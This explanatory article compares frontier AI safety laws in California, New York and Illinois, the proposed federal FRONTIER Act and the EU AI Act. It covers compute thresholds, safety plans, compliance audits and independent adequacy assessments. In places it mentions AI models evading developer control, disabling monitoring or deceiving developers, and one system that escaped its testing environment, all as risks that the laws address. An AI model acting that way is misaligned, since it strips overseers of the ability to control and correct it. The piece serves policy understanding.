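# Mandatory Safety Plans and Independent Audits for Frontier AI: Who Should Be Covered and What It Costs Smaller Developers

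## What frontier AI safety laws cover and who is bound by them

Frontier AI safety laws aim to prevent very large accidents and crimes by putting duties on the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. California enacted the first American one in September 2025. New York and Illinois have followed, and Congress is considering a bill. The European Union's AI Act addresses similar issues. The American laws all require developers above a certain size to write, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. Illinois also requires a yearly outside audit, starting in 2028.

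These laws bind few companies. Businesses that only use, host or build applications on other people's models are not frontier developers, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine explains in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A hospital that uses a chatbot or a start-up that builds a product on someone else's model therefore has no obligations under these laws. Only a handful of models have crossed the threshold so far, according to a legal briefing that Mondaq (2026) published after Illinois acted. The briefing also cites a projection of about 30 models by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, which is one reason people argue so hard about where to set the threshold.

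### The basic terms

The statutes start from the *foundation model*, an AI model trained on broad data, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are familiar examples. A model that only predicts protein shapes probably falls outside the definition, however large it is.

A foundation model becomes a *frontier model* in American law when its *training compute* passes 10^26 operations. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). For scale, an earlier Californian bill, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, as published by the Emerging Technology Observatory, defines a computing cluster as having a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations a second. A cluster of exactly that capacity would take about eleven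 and a half days to reach 10^26 operations at full speed, and longer in practice because real clusters run well below their theoretical maximum. The state laws count the original training run together with any later fine-tuning or other material modification by the developer, so splitting the work into stages does not keep a model under the threshold.

*Catastrophic risk* has a narrower meaning in these laws than in ordinary speech. California's statute, whose text the bill tracker GovBuddy reproduces in *SB 53* (2025), sets the scale at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have contributed materially to the harm in one of a few listed ways:

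- it gave expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- it acted without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack, or in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- it evaded the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information that anyone could find in similar form elsewhere and lawful activity of the federal government. It also doesn't cover biased hiring software, political deepfakes or lost jobs. New York and Illinois use almost the same wording. The federal bill adds cyber weapons to the weapons clause and replaces the states' test of whether the model's help was expert-level with a test of whether it was publicly available.

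Frontier AI safety laws centre on the *safety plan*, which American statutes call a frontier AI framework and define as a developer's written technical and organisational protocols for assessing, managing and reducing catastrophic risk.

### Three kinds of checking

Suppose a developer promises in its safety plan to run a biology test before releasing any new model. People without scientific training will attempt a set of laboratory planning tasks with the model's help, and a second group will attempt them with only a search engine. If the first group does much better, the developer will hold the model back.

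Running that test is a *model evaluation*, which shows how much help the model gives, to whom, and on which tasks. Developers can run these tests themselves or bring in outsiders, and the state laws require the larger developers to disclose how much third-party evaluators were involved.

A *compliance audit* examines the company. The auditor checks whether the developer ran the biology test on every model before release and held back any model that failed. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* will require this kind of audit every year. The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the statute's requirements, which include following the developer's own plan. An auditor could in principle give a clean report to a developer whose biology test is worthless, as long as the developer ran the test when it had promised to.

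An *adequacy assessment* is an outside judgement of whether the plan and the safeguards are good enough, including whether the test is worthless. None of the three state laws requires one. The proposed federal law, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would require one for the very largest developers. *Independent verification organizations* (IVOs), private bodies licensed by the Commerce Department, would assess whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An IVO could conclude that the biology test is too easy to pass, or that the developer should hold models back at a lower score, even if the developer had followed its plan fully. It would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months.

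Summaries of the laws blur the differences between these kinds of checking. For instance, the Mondaq briefing describes the Illinois auditors as examining model risks and mitigations, which sounds like an adequacy assessment, but the bill's text provides for an audit of compliance. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden (2026), also describes the signed law as providing for a compliance audit.

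### Two things called thresholds

The word "threshold" is similarly ambiguous. A *coverage threshold* is the test in a law that decides which models or developers the law binds, such as 10^26 operations. An *action threshold* is the point, defined in a developer's own safety plan, at which the developer must add safeguards to a model or hold it back. Legislatures set coverage thresholds, but the state laws leave action thresholds to developers. SB 53, for example, requires a plan to describe how the company defines and assesses the capability levels that could pose a catastrophic risk, but lets the company choose those levels. The federal bill uses separate names for the two, "coverage thresholds" and "risk thresholds".

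A company can be well over the thresholds for coverage without coming near the thresholds for action in its safety plan. For example, a developer that trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and had revenue of $700 million last year is in the most heavily regulated class in all three states. Suppose its plan requires special safeguards if a model can give a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. The company tests each model it builds, finds no such help, and releases them all. None of the models reaches an action threshold, but the company still has to publish its plan, review it every year and report on each release, and from 2028 it has to pay for an Illinois audit.

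So the fact that a law covers a model is not evidence that the model is dangerous. The laws can also miss a dangerous model. If a developer used half of 10^26 operations to train a model and found that it did give a novice that help, none of the three state laws would bind the developer.

### How the laws came about

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, cited this second kind of gap as one of his reasons for vetoing the state's first attempt, State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047. The bill would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. According to a later California State Assembly committee analysis, developers would have had to write safety protocols before training began and build in the means to shut a model down. The digest of the California Legislature's *SB 1047* adds that, from 2026, developers would have had to hire a third party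 each year to audit their compliance. They would also have had to keep a model off the market if it carried an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harm. None of the three state laws now on the books contains this last prohibition.

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He wrote in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) that by covering only the largest and most expensive models, the bill could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous or more so. He also objected that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, regardless of whether the system was used in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He wanted any law to be based on an empirical study of where AI systems and their capabilities were heading.

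Newsom's first complaint is that the bill covered too little, and his second is that it covered too much. Both follow from using size as a stand-in for danger, because a poor stand-in misses some dangerous models and includes some low-risk ones. Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he wrote that developers must adopt safety protocols, so his message is not a case against regulating.

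Newsom signed Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, exactly a year later. In the meantime, an expert working group had produced a report on frontier AI policy, which the new law's findings cite. SB 53 kept the compute threshold of 10^26 operations that Newsom had criticised, but dropped the $100 million cost test, the audit and the ban on unreasonably risky releases. It requires a safety plan only from *large frontier developers*, those with more than $500 million in revenue, counting affiliates, in the previous calendar year. Developers above the compute threshold but below the revenue threshold have lighter duties, mainly publishing a short report with each new model and promptly reporting serious safety incidents. The legislature more or less conceded the concern about small models that Newsom had raised in his veto, acknowledging in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies, or from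 behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that more legislation may then be necessary.

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. The governor signed it on December 19 after negotiating an amendment, which she signed on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley. The amendment brought the law close to California's. It also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, from the law firm Morrison Foerster.

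That sequence has left lawyers disagreeing about whom the New York law binds. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* repeals the article that the original act created and replaces it with a new one. Under the new article, a frontier model is a foundation model above 10^26 operations, with no cost test, and a large frontier developer is one with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The harm threshold for a catastrophe is more than 50 people. Levi and colleagues write that the law covers only models with more than $100 million in compute costs and defines a catastrophe as harm to 100 people, but neither figure is in the amended statute. The $100 million test comes from the earlier version, as the legislative tracking firm MultiState records in *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). New York's final threshold is therefore the same as California's,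 and the repealed cost test no longer exempts any developer.

Illinois was next, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. The bill had passed the state House unanimously, and OpenAI had endorsed it. It uses the same compute and revenue tests as California's law and adds a yearly outside audit, which California proposed in 2024 and then dropped. Large developers must file disclosure statements from January 1, 2027. The safety plan and the audit are not required until January 1, 2028, according to a timetable in the National Law Review (2026).

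On July 23, less than three weeks after the Illinois signing, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, introduced the FRONTIER Act in Congress as H.R. 9925. Co-sponsor Erin Houchin pointed to an advanced AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The bill uses the same 10^26 threshold as the states but adds two size classes above it, with more duties at each level. Large developers would need a safety plan and a yearly compliance audit, and very large ones would also need an adequacy assessment. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) also describes a clause barring states from imposing their own new obligations on the same subjects.

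That clause may still change. The bill went to two House committees on the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, and Trahan has been rewriting the text, according to a Politico report summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, and it would extend disclosure and audits to AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes. The current Congress ends in the first days of January 2027, and any version that has not passed by then will have to be reintroduced.

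The European Union's AI Act covers far more than catastrophic risk, but it includes a special class of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". It presumes that a model belongs in this class once its training compute passes 10^25 operations. That threshold is a tenth of the American one, so the European rules reach more models. The European Commission can also place a model in the class on other grounds.

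| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | Coverage threshold | Safety plan required? | Outside audit required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Never became law (veto, September 2024) | More than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in training cost | Yes | Yes, yearly |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | More than 10^26 operations; "large" means revenue above $500 million a year | Yes, for large developers | No |
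| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Law; takes effect January 1, 2027 | Same as California SB 53 | Yes, for large developers | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law; plan and audit duties start January 1, 2028 | Same as California SB 53 | Yes, for large developers | Yes, yearly compliance audit for large developers |
| Federal FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Pending in the House; sponsor rewriting it | More than 10^26 operations; "large" means revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months; "very large" means above $5 billion and at least $10 billion | Yes, for large developers | Yes: yearly compliance audit for large developers, plus an IVO's adequacy assessment for very large ones |
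| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | In force | Presumption above 10^25 operations; the Commission can add other models | In substance: providers must assess and mitigate systemic risk | No yearly audit |

The American rows use "large" in two different senses. The three states define it by revenue alone, while the federal bill considers revenue and AI spending together. A young laboratory that earns $100 million a year and has spent $2 billion on AI over three years would be large under the federal bill but not in any of the states, so it would owe no safety plan under state law. A retail group with $20 billion in yearly sales that spends $300 million training one frontier model would be large in all three states but not under the federal bill.

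## What a safety plan must contain and what the auditor must check

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out that California, New York and Illinois built their safety-plan rules on one template. The state dictates very little of a plan's content. The plan's legal force comes from the company's duty to follow what it publishes, and breaking a published promise can lead to a fine.

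### The parts of the plan

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, which codifies the SB 53 duty, lists ten subjects that a plan must cover. The Illinois list is the same.

The core of the plan is a procedure for deciding what to do with a model. The developer sets the thresholds at which it will act and explains how it will test whether a model has reached one. A plan may have several thresholds, such as one for a model that helps novices make known weapons and a higher one for a model that helps specialists design new ones. The plan then describes the mitigations the developer will apply in response to the test results. For a model with dangerous knowledge of biology, these might include training it to refuse certain requests, screening its answers with a second model, or selling access only to vetted laboratories. Before releasing the model, the developer must review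 the test results and decide whether the mitigations are adequate.

The same review applies before a developer uses a model extensively inside the company. A developer might use an unreleased model for months to write code on its own systems, where the model could tamper with code or disable monitoring. The plan must therefore cover risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades the company's oversight. Large developers must also send the state a summary of their internal-use assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they propose. These summaries are exempt from public-records requests.

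The plan must also explain how the company protects unreleased *model weights* from outsiders and its own staff. Weights are the numbers, produced by training, that determine how a model responds. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

The plan must also explain how the company identifies and responds to *critical safety incidents*. California and Illinois define these as:

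- theft, alteration or unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to undermine controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke deception, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

Under this definition, a thief could copy the weights of a frontier model without causing a reportable incident, as long as nobody was killed or injured. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, does not require death or injury for either stolen weights or loss of control.

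The remaining subjects are internal governance, the use of outside evaluators, the adoption of national and international standards, and the process for updating the plan. For each, the plan must describe how the developer "approaches" it, which leaves the developer a lot of discretion. For example, a developer must describe its approach to using outside evaluators, but neither statute requires it to hire any. Neither statute sets a minimum level of security for model weights either.

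Both statutes also let developers choose their own action thresholds, referring only to those "used by the large frontier developer". One company might add safeguards when a model gives novices any measurable help with a pathogen, while another might wait until a model can guide a novice through the whole process.

A developer can also lower its own standards later without anyone's approval. It must review the plan at least once a year, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This matters for enforcement because a company that expects its next model to cross a threshold can raise the threshold first, though it would have to justify the change publicly.

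The federal bill would give a government official some control over the content of safety plans. Section 4 lists nine subjects that largely match the states' ten, though it has no separate entries for applying mitigations or for risks from internal use. It still refers to thresholds that the developer uses. But section 3 would require a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to issue minimum requirements for the plans by rule within 180 days of enactment. These requirements would have to address every subject in section 4, and the Under Secretary would review them each year. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan says plans would have to meet these minimums.

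The Under Secretary could use this power to require every developer to treat substantial help to a novice weapon-maker as an action threshold, but the bill doesn't mandate this. A regulation that only required developers to state their thresholds clearly would also seem to qualify as a minimum requirement, and developers would then keep most of the discretion they have under state law.

### Reports, incidents and fines

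Besides the plan, which covers all of a company's frontier models, developers must publish a transparency report on each new or substantially modified model by the day they release it. Every frontier developer must include a way to contact the company, the release date, the supported languages and output types, the intended uses and any general restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and the other steps they took under the plan. They can put all this in the system card that many already publish with a model. Illinois also requires large developers to provide the summaries in a machine-readable format.

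Developers may redact any of these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify what they removed, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. The laws also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about whether they are following their plans. Statements made in good faith and on reasonable grounds are exempt.

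California requires a developer to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, according to the text of the act in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). Illinois requires a report within 72 hours of when the developer has reason to believe that an incident has occurred. In both states, the deadline falls to 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

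Both states also protect staff who work on critical safety incidents from retaliation if they report a substantial danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give each person who uses it monthly updates on the investigation.

| | Safety plan due | Deadline for incident reports | Maximum civil penalty for breaking the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
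| California SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | January 2027 | 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2028 | 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | One year after enactment | 72 hours | $1 million per violation, with each day counting separately |

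The state fines are small for companies of this size. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of the annual revenue of a developer that only just exceeds the $500 million test. The daily multiplier in the federal bill could raise the penalty to $30 million for a breach that lasted 30 days.

The penalty clauses in California and Illinois also apply only to large frontier developers, so a smaller frontier developer that skips its transparency report or doesn't report an incident faces no fine under them. The federal bill's penalties would apply to every frontier developer.

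### The Illinois audit step by step

The Illinois safety-plan duty starts on January 1, 2028, though law firms' summaries can leave the impression that it starts in 2027. Section 10(a) of the act, as the Illinois General Assembly passed it, creates the duty and opens with the words "Beginning January 1, 2028". Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) says the act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and then immediately describes the duty to disclose safety practices. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the same effective date but adds that certain obligations, including the audit, do not start until January 1, 2028.

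The Illinois act takes effect in January 2027, and duties without a later start date apply from then, including transparency reports and incident reports. So during 2027 a large developer must summarise the assessments it made under its safety plan, even though Illinois does not yet require it to have a plan. This probably matters little in practice, since California has required a plan from companies of the same size since January 2026.

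A company must retain its first auditor within 90 days of qualifying as large or by January 1, 2028, whichever is later. The act sets no deadline for completing the audit, so the first findings may not be published until well into 2028 or later.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the findings. The act doesn't define "financial interest", so it's unclear whether the rule would exclude a firm that also earns consulting fees from the developer. Illinois does not license auditors, but they must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting firm that brings in specialists could therefore qualify.

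The Illinois act entitles the auditor to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. The federal bill's version also covers personnel, records and systems. The Illinois clause mentions only materials, so an auditor who wanted to interview engineers or test the model might have to argue that the act entitles it to.

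The audit covers all of section 10. Besides comparing the company's conduct with its plan, the auditor must check that the plan addresses all ten subjects, that the transparency reports are complete, that the state has received the internal-use summaries, and that the company hasn't made misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The audit doesn't cover incident reporting or whistleblower protection, which are in other sections of the act, but the auditor would still check whether the company followed its own procedure for responding to incidents.

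The act requires auditors to work "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but it doesn't name any standard. It also doesn't specify how deep an audit must go, for example by requiring one of the four proposed AI Assurance Levels, which grade audits by how much access the auditor has and how much confidence the findings deserve.

**Writing the report.** The auditor must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", another term the act leaves undefined. The report must describe and explain any material deviations, and recommend improvements to how the company ensures compliance. It must also contain a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the senior people responsible for the plan have real authority. This part of the audit comes closest to a judgement of quality, but it covers the company's ability to carry out its plan,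 not the plan's merits. The auditor must also list the people involved, disclose conflicts of interest, explain the methods and information used, and sign the report.

Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy on its website, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. It must keep the unredacted report while a frontier model is in use and for five years afterward.

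The act does not clearly entitle state officials to the unredacted audit report. They may ask the developer for access, but the developer may redact what it shows them. Yet the act's public-records exemption covers unredacted audit reports held by the agency, so the drafters seem to have expected officials to obtain some.

**Enforcing the result.** A developer that skips the audit faces the same penalties as one that breaks its plan. An unfavourable report carries no automatic penalty. The attorney general would have to bring a civil action, probably using the report as evidence that the company didn't follow its plan. Nobody else can sue under the act. The act's penalty clause doesn't cover auditors, so an auditor who wrongly signed off on a company would face consequences only under other laws.

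### Two levels of checking in the federal bill

The FRONTIER Act adopts most of the Illinois audit requirement for large developers. Audits would start one year after enactment or 90 days after a company first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Their scope would be narrower than in Illinois in one respect, because the auditor would check compliance only with the developer's own plan, not with the rest of section 4. The auditor's required report therefore wouldn't cover whether the plan met the Under Secretary's minimum requirements, and officials would have to check that themselves.

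Federal officials would see more than Illinois officials do, because a developer that redacted a published document would have to send the Under Secretary the unredacted version. The Justice Department could sue over violations, and so could any state attorney general who had opted in to receive developers' incident reports.

The bill would also require very large developers to undergo continuing assessment by an independent verification organization (IVO). To get a licence, an IVO would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan describing its tests and methods, its staff's qualifications, and how it would keep up with the technology. The Under Secretary would have to find every element of the plan adequate. Developers would have to hire an IVO starting one year after the first licensed IVO had the capacity to take on a client, so a shortage of auditors could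 delay the requirement indefinitely.

The IVO tests whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of each.

Suppose a model's anticipated benefits are worth $40 billion, and it has a 1% chance of contributing to a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected harm is $10 billion, a quarter of the benefits, so the model passes. If the chance of catastrophe were 5%, the expected harm would be $50 billion and the model would fail.

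The arithmetic is simple, but every input is open to dispute. The bill doesn't specify how to value lives, over what period to count benefits, or whether to exclude benefits that existing models already provide. Nobody can reliably estimate a 1% chance of an event that has never happened. An IVO could probably find defensible numbers to approve or reject a model, whichever it wanted.

The benchmark also has a gap even when the numbers are certain. Suppose the developer in the first example could cut the chance of catastrophe from 1% to 0.1% by spending $10 million on better safeguards. That would reduce expected harm by $9 billion. But the model's benefits already outweigh its risks, so on a literal reading of the definition the developer would pass without the safeguards. A test of whether the developer had taken all cost-effective precautions would catch this case. The Under Secretary's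 regulations on assessments might close the gap, since the bill lets them set minimum requirements for how IVOs work.

After each assessment, the IVO's report would have to identify any deficiency and recommend corrective action. The developer would have 14 days to tell the IVO what it had done or intended to do, and the IVO would then have seven days to give its opinion on whether that was enough. Within 30 days of receiving the original report, the developer would have to send the Under Secretary the main findings and the IVO's opinion, and publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. If new information undermined an earlier favourable finding, the IVO would have to issue a supplementary report within seven days. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time.

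The bill does not directly require a developer to adopt the IVO's recommendations. Its penalties cover failing to hire an IVO, refusing it access, failing to give a required response and misrepresenting facts, but not failing to meet the benchmark. The regulations must address "circumstances mandating corrective action", which might create such a requirement. However, that phrase appears among the rules for licensing IVOs and may refer to correction by the IVO itself.

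IVOs have reasons to be both strict and lenient. An IVO would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to fall short, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. That gives an IVO a reason to put its concerns in writing. But the developer chooses its IVO, and people harmed in a catastrophe could sue the IVO only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious physical injury. They would have to prove it by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than usual in civil cases.

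**Emergency orders.** If an IVO determined that a model fell short of the benchmark in a way that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. The Secretary could also act without a referral, and this power would cover the models of all frontier developers, including those too small to need an IVO.

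Before issuing a provisional order, the Secretary would have to make a preliminary determination and give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too pressing to allow notice and a fix. The developer would have ten days after receiving the order to request a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. The Secretary would then have 30 days to reach a decision. A provisional order would expire after 45 days at most, so the Secretary would have to issue a final order with a written finding before then to keep the restrictions in place. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding on the current facts.

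Developers could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington. Until the final order came, they could challenge a provisional one only on constitutional grounds. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and people who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

How often a Secretary could use this power depends partly on how "imminent" is interpreted. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of a disaster. Taken literally, this definition covers a risk that exists today even if the disaster would be years away. A court might well require a more urgent risk, given the ordinary meaning of "imminent" and the short duration of the orders.

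The bill would also limit the government's power by making this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk.

### External evaluation in the European Union

European rules call for outsiders to evaluate the models themselves. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to models with systemic risk. Developers that sign up to the chapter must write a safety framework, choose and justify criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, and report on each model to the European Commission's AI Office.

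In addition to running their own tests, developers must have qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks. The Code waives outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as a comparable model that has already been through the process, or if the developer searched early enough and found no qualified evaluator.

This duty is stricter about testing than the American state laws, which only require developers to describe their approach to outside evaluators and disclose how far they used them. It is looser about compliance than the Illinois law, because the outside evaluators examine the model but don't audit whether the company kept its promises. The AI Office can assess both the model and the company's compliance itself. Under the AI Act, fines for providers of general-purpose models can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a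 company with $20 billion in turnover, 3% is $600 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in Illinois.

### How a weak plan passes one check and fails another

A fictional developer has $8 billion in revenue and $12 billion in AI spending over the past three years, which makes it large under Illinois law and very large under the federal bill. Its safety plan contains a biology test in which ten untrained volunteers spend two hours on laboratory planning tasks with the model's help, and ten others do the same tasks with only a search engine. The company will hold the model back if the volunteers with the model complete at least 90% of the tasks correctly.

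When the company runs the test on its new model, the volunteers with the model complete 70% of the tasks, and those with the search engine complete 25%. Since 70% is below 90%, the company releases the model without extra safeguards.

The Illinois auditor reads the plan and confirms that it covers all ten subjects. The test records show that the company used the right number of volunteers, gave them the full two hours and finished before the release date. A named executive reviewed the results, as the plan requires, and the transparency report states them accurately. The auditor notes only one fault, a quarterly summary that reached the state ten days late, and reports that the company has substantially complied.

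The act requires the company only to describe the thresholds it uses, and the company has done that. An auditor would therefore have a weak case for arguing that the plan violates the statute because a 90% threshold can't identify models that "could pose a catastrophic risk". The auditor would have a better case if the company had publicly claimed that the test showed its model gave novices no meaningful help, because the results contradict that claim and the audit covers misleading statements.

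An IVO would start with the fact that the model nearly tripled the volunteers' success rate, and that the plan contains no reason for treating 70% as safe and 90% as dangerous. With ten people in each group and only two hours, the test may also understate what a determined person could achieve over several weeks. The IVO could conclude that the risk outweighs the model's anticipated benefits unless the company adds safeguards, and recommend a threshold based on the gap between the two groups. It could also conclude that the benefits outweigh the risk, if it judged that planning tasks are a small part of making a weapon and that the model's benefits to medicine are very large.

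If the IVO finds the plan inadequate, the company has 14 days to respond, either by adopting the new threshold or by explaining why it won't. If it refuses, the Under Secretary will receive the IVO's opinion that the response is inadequate, and the public will see a redacted version of the assessment. Unless the Under Secretary's regulations make the correction mandatory, the model can stay on the market until the Secretary finds that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk.

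## The case for a threshold on training compute

Under the American laws, a developer's duties begin once a model's training passes 10^26 operations. Heim and Koessler (2024), of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, make a detailed case for this kind of test in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They argue that training compute is the best measure available for identifying models that deserve a regulator's attention, but a bad one for deciding what safeguards those models need.

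### Why count operations at all

The argument starts from *scaling laws*, the observation that a model's *loss*, a measure of how badly it predicts data, falls fairly predictably as developers put more compute into training. Models with lower loss tend to be better at practical tasks, including some dangerous ones. For example, a model that is good at finding software bugs can also help someone exploit them. More capable models also attract more users who rely on them more heavily, so their failures do more damage.

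None of these links is tight, and Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy for risk". Others, such as the researcher Sara Hooker, doubt that it is good enough to base regulation on. Heim and Koessler defend it mostly on practical grounds, arguing that a regulator needs a measure it can take early and cheaply, and that measures that track risk more closely are much harder to take.

A developer can estimate training compute before training starts from the planned model size and amount of data. Companies do this anyway, because they have to budget for runs that occupy tens of thousands of chips. These estimates allow the American laws to bind a company as soon as it "initiates" the training of a frontier model, before there is a finished model to test.

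Outsiders can also check a developer's reported training compute without seeing the model's design or its training data. A cloud company knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long. In Heim and Koessler's example, one Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. Reaching 10^26 would therefore take about 530,000 chip-weeks, or 20,000 of these chips for six months. A customer that rented that much but reported a training run of 10^25 operations would need to explain the difference. The difference might be legitimate, because companies also use chips for experiments and for serving customers. The check is also weaker when a developer owns its data centre.

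Training compute is also hard to game. A company could train a model to do badly on a particular test while keeping the ability the test is meant to measure. But with a given training method, using less compute generally produces a weaker model.

Finally, the threshold leaves out developers who can't afford to reach it. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that a training run of 10^25 operations cost about $7 million in computing, and one of 10^26 about $70 million. They left out staff and experiments, and assumed that an Nvidia H100 chip rented for $1.80 an hour, which they thought rather optimistic. Even $70 million is far more than most start-ups and university laboratories can spend.

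This protection weakens as computing gets cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys in machine-learning chips doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, the $70 million run would cost about $35 million by late 2026 and $17.5 million by the end of 2028. The states' separate revenue test limits what a small company would have to do if it crossed the compute threshold, but more companies would still file reports.

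### What should follow from crossing the line

Heim and Koessler want compute to serve only as an "initial filter". They argue that because compute is a crude measure, it should trigger duties that are cheap and easy to reverse, such as notifying the government, testing the model and assessing its risks. The test results should then determine which safeguards the developer must adopt. A regulator could also require a few precautions at the compute threshold, such as protecting the model's weights from theft, as long as the developer could drop them if the model turned out to be harmless.

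Other regulators also use thresholds to decide what needs closer scrutiny. The US Environmental Protection Agency begins its ecological risk assessments by checking whether the concentration of a contaminant exceeds a set level, and does a fuller study only if it does. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their systemic risks. The law needs a cutoff, even though a platform with 44 million users could easily do more harm than one with 46 million.

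Suppose two developers each train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. Tests show that the first model gives novices substantial help in growing a pathogen and the second gives them none. On Heim and Koessler's view, the law should require both developers to run the tests but only the first to restrict access to its model, because compute alone should not trigger that restriction.

The American laws mostly follow this advice, since compute alone triggers mainly reporting duties and the state laws let developers choose their own safeguards. But a developer that proved its model harmless would still count as a frontier developer under these laws and have to file reports.

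### How to count the operations

The American laws specify the number but not how to calculate it. Heim and Koessler noted in 2024 that no standard method existed, and recommended guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. A common approximation for language models is:

**training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens**

A model's parameters are its adjustable numbers, including its weights, and tokens are the pieces of words that make up its training data. Processing one token takes roughly two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more per parameter.

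The formula uses *active* parameters because many large models send each token through only part of the network. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 100 billion of them on each token counts as a 100-billion-parameter model here. This is one reason compute is a better legal test than the total number of parameters, which a developer can increase without making the model much more capable.

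A developer trains a model with 100 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens:

6 × (1 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^25 operations

This is above the EU threshold and about an eighth of the American one. A second developer trains a model with 500 billion active parameters on 34 trillion tokens:

6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3.4 × 10^13) = 1.02 × 10^26 operations

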